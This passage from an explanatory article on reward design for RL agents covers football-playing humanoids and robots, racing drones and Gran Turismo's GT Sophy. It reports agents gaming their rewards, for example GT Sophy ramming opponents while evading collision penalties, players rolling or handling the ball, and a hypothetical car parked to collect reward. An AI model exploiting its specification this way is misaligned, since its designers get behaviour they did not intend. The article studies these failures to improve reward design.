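The researchers therefore trained the players in stages. The players first learned to imitate about an hour and 45 minutes of recorded human football movements. They then practised four drills, each with its own designed reward: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target. In dribbling, for example, a player earned e^(−x/2) at each step, where x is the ball's distance from a moving target. This term is 1 when the ball is at the target and 0.37 when it is two units away. The player also earned reward for its own speed towards the ball and for the ball's speed towards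 the target.

In the last stage, two-a-side matches, the reward had almost the same four parts as in 2019, but only the player on each team nearest the ball was rewarded for running towards it. Population-based training again adjusted the weights of these parts, this time with 16 agents selected by match results. A further penalty discouraged movements unlike those from the drills.

Liu and colleagues trained three other versions to see which parts were necessary:

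| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | The strongest players |
| Reward for goals only | Scored, but moved slowly and could not get up after falling |
| No drills | In two of three runs, players rolled along the ground; in the third, they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
| Extra rewards for kicking towards a teammate and covering more of the pitch | Good players, but weaker than those from the full method |

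Rewarding only goals was a fairly generous test of a sparse reward here, because the players had already learned from human recordings and four designed drills. Even so, they did not learn to stand up with this reward. A player on the ground can do little for its team, but a goal many seconds later gives it almost no information about how to move its knees.

The players that rolled or used their hands broke no rule, because the simulated game does not penalize handball or lying down. Rolling is easier to learn than running and still gets a player to the ball. The drills corrected this behavior by making running the normal way to move, so the designers did not have to write a penalty for every ugly alternative.

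The extra teamwork rewards had a different problem. Players trained with them stood up, ran and controlled the ball as well as players trained without them, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. Passing to a teammate and kicking towards the goal often conflict, and players receive the passing reward even when a shot would be better. The researchers add that 16 agents may be too few for population-based training to set so many weights.

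Teamwork developed without these rewards. Teammates crowded around the ball more and more during the first day of training. By the end of training, when one player was close to the ball, the other stayed away more than 85% of the time, and about 40% of passes travelled more than ten metres. The reward for approaching the ball gave some indirect help. Unlike the 2019 reward, which went to both players, it went only to the player nearest the ball, so that player's teammate lost nothing by running into space.

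The final stage of training took 80 billion steps and six weeks, after up to 5 billion steps for each drill. The designed terms still mattered even after training, when the reward for approaching the ball made up most of a player's expected reward, except around shots, where the reward for scoring became significant.

### Rewards that protect a robot

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained agents in simulation, where players can fall thousands of times without damage, and then ran them on real robots without further training. Each robot was 51 centimetres tall and had 20 motorised joints. Two robots played one-against-one on a pitch five metres long, while cameras around it tracked them and the ball.

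Their reward was a weighted sum of several terms, which fall into three groups. The humanoids' match rewards are alongside for comparison:

| Purpose | Simulated humanoids | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Scoring; not conceding | Scoring; not conceding |
| Help with learning | Nearest player's speed towards the ball; ball's speed towards the goal | Forward speed; contact with the ball |
| Protection of the robot and transfer from simulation | None | Staying upright; low torque (turning force) at the knees |

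The robots' reward also included a penalty for interfering with the opponent. This penalty resembles a foul rule, which the simplified game lacked, and it may have prevented some collisions.

The third group meets a need that the rules of football don't cover. A goal counts the same whether or not the scorer has damaged its knee, and a simulated knee never wears out. Bansal and colleagues could fade out their reward for standing once their wrestlers knew how to compete, but these terms must stay in place. Without a penalty for knee torque, the agent would play harder and break the robot.

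A torque penalty discourages an agent from straining the robot but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and a violent kick incurs 0.2 in torque penalties. If the kick raises the chance of scoring by 30 percentage points, it increases the expected reward by 0.1, so the agent should use it, however expensive the repair. A higher penalty would prevent this but might also keep the robot from running. Haarnoja and colleagues tuned their reward weights through an extensive search and suggest that constrained reinforcement learning might work better, where the designer limits a quantity such as torque and the agent maximises its other rewards within that limit.

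The researchers also protected the robots in ways that didn't involve the reward. They restricted the range of each joint and smoothed the agent's commands, so that each new command to the motors was 80% the previous one and 20% the agent's latest choice. They fitted bumpers to the robots' bodies and replaced forearms that caught on the cables. The solo practice for scoring goals ended whenever the agent fell over, which works like a penalty because the agent loses any reward it could have earned afterwards.

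As with the humanoids, the match rewards were not enough to teach untrained agents. Agents that started with full matches never learned to score, and either rolled on the ground or stood upright, depending on the set-up. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore trained two separate skills first: getting up, and scoring against an opponent that fell over almost at once. The agent then learned to combine them while playing past copies of itself. The researchers had to supply key body positions for getting up, and they note that these would be hard to choose for more dynamic robots.

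The finished agent moved far better than the robot's existing scripted controllers:

| Skill | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed from a standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Ball speed with a run-up | – | 2.77 m/s |

The robot turned by pivoting on the corner of one foot, a movement that would be hard to script. It also learned to defend. In ten trials with an opponent standing at the ball, it first moved between the ball and its own goal, then approached. When the opponent was elsewhere, it went straight to the ball. The penalty for conceding a goal was enough to teach this behaviour, which some robot football teams program by hand.

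When the agent had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation but 29 of 50 on the real robot. Despite the protective terms, the researchers had to service the robots regularly because their performance declined quickly as hip joints worked loose and position sensors drifted. The agent's movements were also so sensitive to battery charge that each robot could play for only five to ten minutes at a time.

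## Drone racing: one track trained with both kinds of reward

A racing drone always has a definite target, the next gate, whereas a football player has to reach the ball before it can score. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races on a 75-metre course with seven gates, won by the first drone to complete three laps. Pilots could continue after a crash if their drone still flew. If neither drone could finish, the one that had got further won.

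An untrained drone crashes long before the end of its first lap, so it learns nothing from a reward for winning. Designers have usually rewarded drones for getting closer to the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared this reward with one for passing gates and leading at the end of a lap. They used the same drones and tracks for both rewards and trained with and without an opponent, so their study is unusually close to a direct test of the two kinds of reward.

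### The progress reward

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, explain that lap time alone comes too rarely to show a drone which of its actions helped. They used the progress reward:

rₜ = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

Here dₜ is the distance in metres from the drone to the centre of the next gate at step t. When the drone passes a gate, the target switches to the following one. Kaufmann and colleagues used the same reward, multiplied by a weight, for their drone Swift. Each group added other terms:

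| Purpose | Song and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth flight | −0.01 × speed of rotation | Penalty for fast or abrupt turning commands |
| Seeing the course | None | Reward for pointing the camera at the next gate |
| Avoiding crashes | −10 for a collision | −5 for a collision or for leaving the course |
| Finishing | +10 | None |

Only the reward for finishing could come from the rules, and even that is unclear because Song and colleagues describe it once as a reward for completing the race and once as a reward for lasting to the end of the training episode. Neither list has a term that depends on an opponent.

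Swift needed the camera term because it flew with onboard sensors alone, and seeing the next gate improved its estimate of its own position. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest race time. Four of its ten defeats were caused by collisions with the opponent and four by collisions with a gate. Human pilots could slow down when they had a clear lead, but Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it may have taken too much risk when it was leading and too little when it was behind.

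Most designers still use this kind of reward. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a paper on training and deploying drones, describes the typical racing reward as a heavily weighted reward for progress, a large penalty for crashing and a sparse reward for success.

### What the progress reward adds up to

The following calculations are not from these papers. Over one leg of the course, from one gate to the next, the progress rewards add up to

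(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ

All the distances in between cancel, so if the drone flies through the centre of each gate, the total is the distance between the gates, regardless of its path or flight time.

A faster drone therefore earns more reward only if rewards are discounted or episodes have a time limit. Suppose two gates are 10 metres apart, the drone acts 50 times a second, and γ is 0.99. Without discounting, the total reward for flying between the gates is 10 at any speed. With discounting, it is about 7.9 at 10 metres per second and 6.3 at 5 metres per second. A time limit has a similar effect because a faster drone passes more gates before the episode ends. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift in episodes of 1,500 steps.

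A drone that cuts a corner earns slightly less reward. If it crosses a gate half a metre from the centre, on the side nearer the next gate, it misses half a metre of progress on this leg and starts the next leg closer to its target, with less progress left to make. This may be one reason why Song and colleagues' drones flew nearer to the gate centres with the progress reward than with an alternative objective.

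The progress reward is not potential-based shaping. A potential based on distance to the next gate would subtract the length of the new leg each time the target switched. The progress reward has no such deduction, so the drone earns a net reward for completing each leg. It needs this because neither group included a separate reward for passing a gate.

If a wall stands in front of the gate, 4 metres from the drone, the drone must first move out to 6 metres from the gate to get round the wall. It receives −2 on the way out and +6 on the way in, a total of 4, the same as for a direct flight. The detour doesn't lower the undiscounted total, but the loss comes first, so a drone that gives up after the outward part has only lost reward.

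Discounting makes this worse. Suppose the distance changes by 0.1 metres a step and γ is again 0.99. The whole detour then has a discounted return of about 1.88, while flying 2 metres towards the wall and hovering there returns 1.82 and is much easier to discover. The rewards from later gates make the detour clearly better, but the drone has to get round the wall before it can receive any of them.

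Small changes to the formula alter these totals. *MonoRace* (2026), which describes a racing drone with a single camera, caps the progress rewarded in each step to encourage safer flight. If the cap corresponds to 10 metres per second, a drone flying straight at the gate at 20 metres per second gets credit for only half the distance. One reward in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) multiplies progress towards the gate by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how well the camera lines up with the gate, but subtracts movement away from the gate in full. With a factor of 0.5, the detour earns −2 + 3 = 1 instead of 4, and with a factor below one third, its total is negative. These designers added a separate reward for passing the gate, which can outweigh the loss.

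### Why the progress reward beat a planned route

Song and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning had overtaken optimal control, which uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the commands that best meet a chosen objective. They compared reinforcement learning with two optimal control methods. Trajectory tracking plans the fastest flight in advance, which takes hours of computing, and then keeps the drone as close as possible to its planned position at each moment. Contouring control follows a planned path without set times and balances making progress along the path against staying close to it.

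The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights. All three methods relied on the simple model of the drone, and the other two tests measured how well they coped when the model was wrong:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
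| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Earlier researchers had made trajectory tracking reliable on a real drone, but only by limiting its thrust, which raised the lap time to 6.12 seconds.

Song and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had beaten optimal control because it was better at optimising or because it had a better objective. To test the first explanation, they gave reinforcement learning the trajectory-tracking objective. It followed the planned trajectory less closely than optimal control did, and both methods performed badly in the realistic simulator. To test the second, they trained one drone to track the trajectory and another on the progress reward, with the same learning algorithm and without randomising the simulator. In the realistic simulator, the drone trained on progress passed every gate and the other failed. They concluded that reinforcement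 learning had won because it optimised a better objective.

The experiment is good evidence against making a drone follow a timed plan. A drone that falls behind its planned position has to chase it, perhaps into a gate frame, while a drone rewarded for progress can continue from wherever it is. The experiment is weaker evidence for the progress reward in particular, because Song and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train a drone on the contouring objective, the closer rival, and they call all three objectives proxies for finishing in the shortest time. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper about driving at the limit of a car's grip, describes a progress reward for simulated cars as the contouring objective with the planner removed. If so, removing the planner may have mattered more than changing the objective.

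Pasumarti and colleagues make the same criticism of the progress reward. They argue that it still prescribes how the drone should race, because it keeps the drone near the straight line between gates and penalises the detours needed to avoid obstacles, block or overtake. The sum above supports only part of this argument. Before discounting, a detour doesn't reduce the total reward, but the drone has to lose reward during the detour before it can learn that the total is unchanged.

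### A reward for gates, laps and leading

Pasumarti and colleagues removed progress and used these terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | 50 |
| Turning | −0.15 × (roll rate² + pitch rate²) − 0.05 × yaw rate² |
| A crash that ends the flight | −2 |
| Any other contact | −0.1 |

Roll, pitch and yaw are rotations about the drone's three axes, and the penalty applies to the rotation rates that the drone commands. The published formula has an extra minus sign that would reward turning, but the paper describes the term as a way to save energy. The researchers chose the sizes of the rewards by experiment.

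The paper's introduction describes this as "rewarding agents only for finishing a lap before their opponent", which leaves out most of the table. The rules of racing cover gates, laps and who is ahead, so the events in the first three rows come from the rules, but their point values don't. No race awards points for passing a gate, let alone twice as many to the leader. The rules don't penalise turning, and a pilot who crashes loses only time or the race.

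The reward is also not very sparse. A drone flying alone on the simpler track passed a gate about every 0.9 seconds, or 44 steps, which is far more often than a footballer scores. By the strict definition the reward is dense, because the turning penalty applies at nearly every step, but the large rewards come at few steps and none of them depends on the route between gates.

Maximizing the reward is also slightly different from winning. The researchers tested their drones over three laps, but there is no extra reward for finishing the third lap first. Suppose drone A leads for two laps on a track with six gates, and drone B overtakes it at the start of the third and wins. Before penalties and discounting, A receives 110 + 110 + 30 = 250 and B receives 30 + 30 + 110 = 170. The loser therefore gets a higher reward than the winner, though a drone that leads throughout still gets the highest.

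### Flying alone

The experiment had four versions:

| | One drone | Two drones learning together |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense reward** | Progress | Progress, plus a reward for gaining on the opponent |
| **Sparse reward** | Gates and laps | Gates and laps, with more for leading |

The drones were 32-gram Crazyflies. The simpler track was a figure of eight with five gates, one of which the drones crossed twice a lap. The more complex track had six gates and a split-S, a half-loop down from one gate to another. Each track also had a version with obstacles, placed so that the drones had to move away from a gate before they could reach it. The drones had no sensors for the obstacles, so they had to learn where the obstacles were.

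Pasumarti and colleagues first tested the drones that had trained alone, with 50 simulated three-lap runs in each condition. The table shows average lap times and the share of runs that the drones completed:

| Track | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s, 100% | 5.29 s, 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 5.72 s, 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s, 98% | 6.42 s, 94% |
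| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 10.08 s, 0% |

Without obstacles, the progress reward produced laps 11–13% faster than the sparse reward did. With obstacles, policies trained with the progress reward never completed a run, while those trained with the sparse reward flew the figure of eight almost perfectly. On the complex track with obstacles, the sparse reward led to a few single laps but no complete run.

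The drones trained on progress failed in different ways on the two obstacle courses. They had 175 collisions with gates and obstacles on the figure of eight and none on the complex track. The lack of collisions there could mean that they stopped in front of the wall, as in the detour calculation, but they may have hit the ground or left the course instead.

Other researchers have since used the progress reward to train drones to race around obstacles, so Pasumarti and colleagues overstate the problem when they call this failure inherent in that reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combined progress with six other terms and report a 100% success rate in courses with obstacles, including flights by a real drone at up to 8 metres per second. Their drone could see the obstacles with a depth camera, and the obstacles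 may not have required such awkward detours.

It also took a good deal of design work. Sun and colleagues set eight weights and trained in three stages, first without obstacles, then with obstacles at low speed, and finally with more obstacles at full speed. They also had to balance the reward for keeping clear of obstacles against the reward for passing through gates, because a gate frame is itself an obstacle and a drone that avoids every obstacle flies around the gate.

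Mostly sparse rewards can also work without an opponent. *AirDreamer* (2026) describes a drone that navigates towards a goal and learns partly by using a learned model of the world to predict the results of its actions. The rewards at the end of a flight outweigh three small designed terms, including one for progress, so the drone can back out of a dead end even though doing so loses progress.

### What the opponent added

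Pasumarti and colleagues then raced the four kinds of drone against each other in simulation, with 50 three-lap races for each pair on each track. The drones trained against a competitor with the sparse reward won 91.17% of their races on average. They beat the drones trained alone with the progress reward in all 50 races on the plain figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the complex track, so they were better racers even where the progress reward worked well.

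The average somewhat overstates their skill because half of the races had obstacles, and most of their opponents couldn't complete those courses. The published figures imply that they won at least 97% of races with obstacles and between 82% and 86% without. Their lowest win rates were on the plain figure of eight, where they won 62% of races against the drones trained alone with the sparse reward and 66% against those trained with a competitor and the dense reward. The researchers attribute many of the races they didn't win to opponents that flew into them or behaved erratically.

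The four-way design helps to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of competition. When a drone trained alone, switching to the sparse reward let it complete the figure of eight with obstacles but made it slower on the plain tracks. Adding a competitor to the sparse reward recovered the lost speed and let the drone complete the complex track with obstacles. Adding a competitor to the dense reward did not help. Those drones often lost more races than drones trained alone with the same reward, and they still failed on tracks with obstacles. Success on all the tracks therefore needed both the sparse reward and competition.

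The separation isn't perfect, because a competitor also changes what the sparse reward encourages. A drone flying alone is never behind, so it presumably earns the leader's 10 points at every gate, and speed matters only through discounting or a time limit. In a race, arriving second halves the reward for a gate and forfeits the 50 points for the lap. The competitor therefore makes speed valuable from one gate to the next, as the progress reward was meant to do. It may also provide better practice, as evenly matched opponents did for the simulated wrestlers, but the experiment can't distinguish the two effects.

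When drones raced against a competitor, the dense reward also included a term for overtaking. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that this term and the one for progress were hard to balance. They did not test drones trained first with the progress reward and then with the sparse reward alone, the way Bansal and colleagues used their movement reward. Such a test would show whether the progress reward does lasting harm or only needs to be removed at some point in training.

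The kind of opponent seems to matter as well. *Learning to Overtake in Drone Racing via Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Pasumarti, 2025), a course project from earlier that year, trained a drone against an already trained opponent that no longer learned. The reward combined progress with a competitive term, which was either dense (for being ahead) or sparse (for passing a gate while ahead). When the drone's neural network had no memory, it never overtook with either term. Pasumarti thought the drone had seen too little besides the back of its opponent, and suggested self-play as a remedy. In the later study, two drones trained together from scratch did learn to overtake without memory. This supports the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because the simulator, track and reward also differed.

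### Blocking, caution and real drones

The drones trained with the sparse reward and a competitor adjusted their flying to the state of the race. On the complex track, one of them averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed. Its speed at the last gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 metres per second. The reward explains this caution, which Swift lacked. Once the opponent is out, the drone earns 10 for every gate and 50 for every lap at almost any speed, so the main way to lose reward is to crash.

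The researchers also describe a block in a race between real drones. The leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its opponent to the outside, where it hit the frame. This one example doesn't show how often the drones blocked, but the reward encourages blocking because an opponent that crashes can no longer take the lead. The reward doesn't account for whether the move is fair, which designers of car-racing agents have tried to address by adding reward terms.

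The researchers trained the drones entirely in simulation, then flew them in the real world without further training. On the figure of eight, average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.76 metres per second for the drone trained alone with the progress reward, and by 0.43 for the drone trained against a competitor with the sparse reward. The second drone also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the figure of eight with obstacles in the real world. The researchers suspect that a changing opponent exposed it to more varied situations, much as randomising the simulator does. But the two drones were trained with different rewards as well as different competition, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

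The real races are too few to rank the drones. Each pair flew three races on a track, and if two drones were equally good and no race ended in a draw, a given drone would still win all three one time in eight. On the complex track, the sparse-trained drone won two races against the solo progress-trained drone and drew the third after a collision. On the figure-of-eight track, it beat the same drone head to head, but the two had the same average win rate against all opponents.

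The drone trained with a competitor and the dense reward transferred badly to the real world and consistently lost to the other drones, but all three of its races against the sparse-trained drone ended in draws. The sparse-trained drone crashed twice when it was clearly ahead and once as both rushed for the first gate. It had learned alongside only one competitor, and an opponent that flew badly in an unfamiliar way was enough to disrupt it.

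### Larger races in 2026

Follow-up work in 2026 reused or extended the study but did not repeat its comparison of rewards. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the study's simulation set-up to train a coach for human pilots. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) cite the study as an example of two-player racing with sparse rewards, but return to a dense reward for races with up to four drones.

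The reward at each step was progress along the course, minus penalties for turning and for flying very close to an opponent, plus a small amount for position in the race. In a four-drone race, the leader earned 0.01 a step and the last drone 0.0025. Over a five-second lap at 50 steps a second, leading earned about 1.9 more than being last, while progress round the 75-metre course earned tens of points. A collision ended the episode in most cases and brought a further penalty.

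Geles and colleagues put more effort into choosing opponents. In their "league play", a learning drone usually raced past versions of itself and otherwise raced drones from a fixed pool of 20, some of which had trained alone and ignored their opponents. The drones learned to overtake, block and give way, so racing tactics can be learned with a progress reward. In five one-against-one races with Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the drones completed every lap, while he completed 53% of the distance on average. Geles and colleagues used no obstacles and trained no drones on a sparse reward, so their results can't show which reward is better.

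These results help to explain the crashes in the earlier study. Geles and colleagues also trained groups of four drones together without past versions of the drones or outside opponents, similar to how Pasumarti and colleagues trained their pairs. The drones in each group learned to avoid collisions almost perfectly by settling on different racing lines. But when each drone raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the distance, compared with about 90% for drones from league play.

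In 64,000 simulated races between mixed groups of four, the drones that had trained alone took the most first places and also crashed the most. Their average lap was 4.93 seconds, compared with 4.96 for the drones from league play, which finished far more often. Geles and colleagues accept that the crash-prone drones might be the better choice if only first place counts. A reward given only for winning would then favour them, though the drones' owner might prefer a few more second places and less damage.

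## Car racing: sportsmanship as a reward, written by people and by language models

A racing drone that pushes its opponent into a gate loses almost no reward, because its reward has no term for fairness. Motor racing has rules against such moves, and officials called stewards apply them by watching each incident and deciding who caused it and how serious it was. A simulator that detects only whether two cars touched leaves out most of that judgement.

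Researchers at Sony AI faced this problem while training GT Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. They wrote penalties for collisions by hand and revised them until drivers and stewards accepted the agent's behaviour. In 2025, Sony AI researchers tried having a language model write the entire reward from a one-sentence instruction to win fairly.

### Judging a collision

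Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, explain that small accidental contacts are fairly common in racing and generally acceptable. For worse contact, stewards can impose a penalty, and the game then slows the car to 100 kilometres per hour in certain parts of the track. The written rules are ambiguous, and stewards also consider the context, including what happens to the cars right afterwards. A light touch may do nothing on a straight but make a driver lose control going into a corner.

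GT Sophy received a signal when its car touched another, but no information about who was to blame. A steward's ruling would have been a reward from the game's rules. But GT Sophy drove more than 45,000 hours just to master laps without opponents, and stewards could not have watched racing on that scale, so the designers had to write a substitute reward.

One referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* thought the paper spent too long on etiquette, which seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. The researchers replied that whether a collision is acceptable depends on the context, and that an agent penalized too heavily for collisions avoids passing.

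### GT Sophy's reward, term by term

GT Sophy made ten decisions a second. Its reward at each step was a weighted sum of the terms below, with different weights for each of three tracks. The fastest track was the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the 24 Hours of Le Mans.

| Term | Value at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line of the track; zero while off course |
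| Leaving the course | −(time off course) × speed²; on Sarthe, −(time off course) × speed |
| Walls | −(time touching a wall) × speed² |
| Tyre slip (not on Sarthe) | A penalty that grows with the amount and angle of the slip |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent; negative if the opponent gains |
| Any collision | −1, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² when GT Sophy hits a car in front |
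| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | A further −1 for hitting a car from behind or the side on a straight, or for a collision in a bend unless an opponent ran into the back of GT Sophy |

No term rewards winning or finishing in a particular place. Race results mattered only after training, when the researchers chose from thousands of saved policies. They filtered these by lap time and collisions, tested them on set tasks, and ran a tournament with the real event's points system. A committee then picked the candidates most likely to win with few penalties, and test drivers raced against them. Human judgement of sportsmanship therefore shaped the final agent through both the reward and this selection.

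The progress term is the car-racing version of the drones' progress reward. An earlier project, *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used it for the same reason as the drone designers. The project also tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall, but depending on the penalty's size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still. Making the penalty depend on the car's kinetic energy solved this, and GT Sophy's wall penalty similarly grows with the square of speed.

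The GT Sophy team also tested a reward closer to the rules of a time trial, in which every step carries the same penalty, so the best policy finishes as soon as possible. The agent did not learn to complete the track, according to a line from the draft paper quoted by a referee. Discounting may explain this. A lap of the Maggiore track takes about 1,140 steps, and with GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896, a reward at the end of the lap has less than a hundred-thousandth of its full weight at the start.

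The reward penalty for leaving the course affected lap times differently on Maggiore and Sarthe. On Maggiore, agents trained without it were slower, averaging 115.07 seconds a lap instead of 114.47, and stayed within the limits on 90% of laps instead of 98%. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes an agent trained without it on Sarthe that cut corners and lapped faster, but would have received a 28-second penalty in a real race. Corners on Sarthe are easy to cut and speeds are high, which is also why the formula for that track uses speed instead of its square. A tenth of a second off course at 300 kilometres per hour gives −9,000 with the squared formula and −30 with the Sarthe formula.

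Rewarding progress alone did not teach the agent to overtake. It learned to follow fast opponents, collecting reward for progress without risking a crash. The passing reward made overtaking worthwhile, and removing it lowered the average score in team races from about 20 points to 15. GT Sophy earned this reward only for opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. The penalty for losing ground equalled the reward for gaining it, so the agent could not accumulate reward by repeatedly dropping back and catching up. The bicycle agent of the 1990s had accumulated reward in a similar way by riding in circles.

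With discounting, though, the gains and losses no longer cancel. Suppose GT Sophy gains 10 metres on a rival and loses them ten seconds later. When the agent makes its decision, the loss counts for 35% of its full value, so the net reward is 6.5. If the agent waits ten seconds and then gains 10 metres for good, the reward is worth 3.5. The passing term therefore favours a short-lived pass now over a lasting one later.

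GT Sophy raced impatiently. Wurman and colleagues report that it took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the opponent enough room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty. J. Christian Gerdes, who refereed the paper and works on automated race cars, noticed that three GT Sophy cars in one race fell behind the leaders while running close together, and blamed a passing reward that covered too short a time. The discounting supports his explanation, but the researchers did not test a longer horizon in traffic.

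### Too timid, then too aggressive

A collision penalty sets how much risk an agent should accept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding the level of risk at which a reward makes an agent indifferent between taking the risk and avoiding it, then asking whether people would accept that level. If a successful pass earns a reward of 10 and a collision brings a penalty of 90, the agent should attempt any pass with less than a 10% chance of a collision. If the penalty is 990, the limit falls to 1%. With that penalty, the agent should never try to pass if opponents cause collisions in 2% of passes whatever it does.

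Early versions of GT Sophy behaved much like this second agent. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the first reward for racing in traffic penalised every collision, including those that opponents caused, and that the agent sometimes braked around other cars or gave way to them. As a demonstration, the researchers trained an agent with a very large penalty. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove alone.

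The researchers next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled collisions to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, using those examples and conversations with stewards. In every version, the agent found a way to hit opponents without triggering the penalty. Just over a week before its first public event, in July 2021, it was ramming cars out of the way and blocking too aggressively. The test drivers warned that officials would disqualify it.

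In the remaining week, the researchers combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for rear-end and unsporting collisions. The small penalty meant that the agent was penalised for every contact, while the larger ones could punish clear offences without making it avoid other cars altogether. When the researchers later removed parts of the collision penalties as a test, the agents became noticeably more aggressive, and drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

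In the July event, four GT Sophy cars lost to four leading Japanese players by 70 points to 86. The GT Sophy team received two penalties for collisions and one warning, while the human team received one penalty. The agent still drove too cautiously at times, and on Sarthe it slowed and moved aside to let a human driver pass. In the October rematch, GT Sophy won by 104 to 52. By then the researchers had enlarged the neural network, improved the practice scenarios and opponents, and made small changes to the reward, so the result does not show how much the reward contributed.

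Even the improved reward did not solve the problems at the start of races at Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through smoothly, but races with human drivers always involved some bumping. After trying many variations of the reward, the researchers used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race.

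### Opponents that make the penalties work

The same penalty can produce a timid or an aggressive driver depending on who the agent practises against. Self-play was a poor choice here because a human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself will not expect this and may hit the car in front. It then receives a penalty for what was partly the other driver's misjudgement. Wurman and colleagues note that chess and Go do not have this problem.

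Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents and raced them on Sarthe against the October version of GT Sophy:

| Practice opponents | Behaviour of the resulting agents |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers | Middling scores and many collisions that they may have caused |
| Earlier agents that tended to cause accidents | Few points, because they avoided other cars |
| A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | The best scores and the fewest questionable collisions |

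The second group had apparently learned that being near another car usually ended in a crash. Keeping away was a sensible response to a penalty that ignored fault. The designers chose the final mixture by hand.

Some situations useful for training also depend on opponents. To practise a slipstream pass, in which a car gains speed in the low-drag air behind another, GT Sophy needed an opponent in the right place on a long straight. If its opponents always drove on the right, it would learn to pass only on the left. With help from a retired Gran Turismo competitor, the researchers set up practice scenarios for important moments on each track. In some of them, simple controllers kept an opponent on a chosen line.

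One referee objected that people had guided almost everything, including the input data, the reward, the opponents and the final choice of policy. The researchers answered that human judgement was necessary because nobody had defined sportsmanship precisely. Both points seem fair. The agent discovered how to drive and overtake, but people decided what counted as acceptable driving.

The reward did carry over within the game. In a further test without opponents, Sony AI used the same kind of time-trial reward to train an agent on the 20.8-kilometre Nürburgring Nordschleife. It lapped in 5 minutes 22.975 seconds, nearly four seconds faster than the best human player. Later agents that drove from camera images also reused most of the reward's terms. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) added penalties for jerky steering. *A Champion-level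 Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) combined those penalties with the terms for racing in traffic, in a newer game in the series.

### The trouble with trial and error

GT Sophy's designers worked by the usual trial and error, training an agent, watching it drive and changing the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Through computational experiments and a study of experts at work, they also found that rewards can become fitted to one learning algorithm and its settings. A reward that seems to its designer to describe the task well may only compensate for the weaknesses of the algorithm in use. With another algorithm, it may give worse results than a reward that looked inferior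 at first.

Booth and colleagues also saw experts judge how good each step was, although a learning algorithm maximises the total reward. Suppose a racing reward gives 0.1 for each step without contact and 10 for overtaking a car. At ten steps a second, a car that parks beside the track for 150 seconds receives 150, as much as it would for overtaking 15 cars, even though both numbers in the reward look reasonable.

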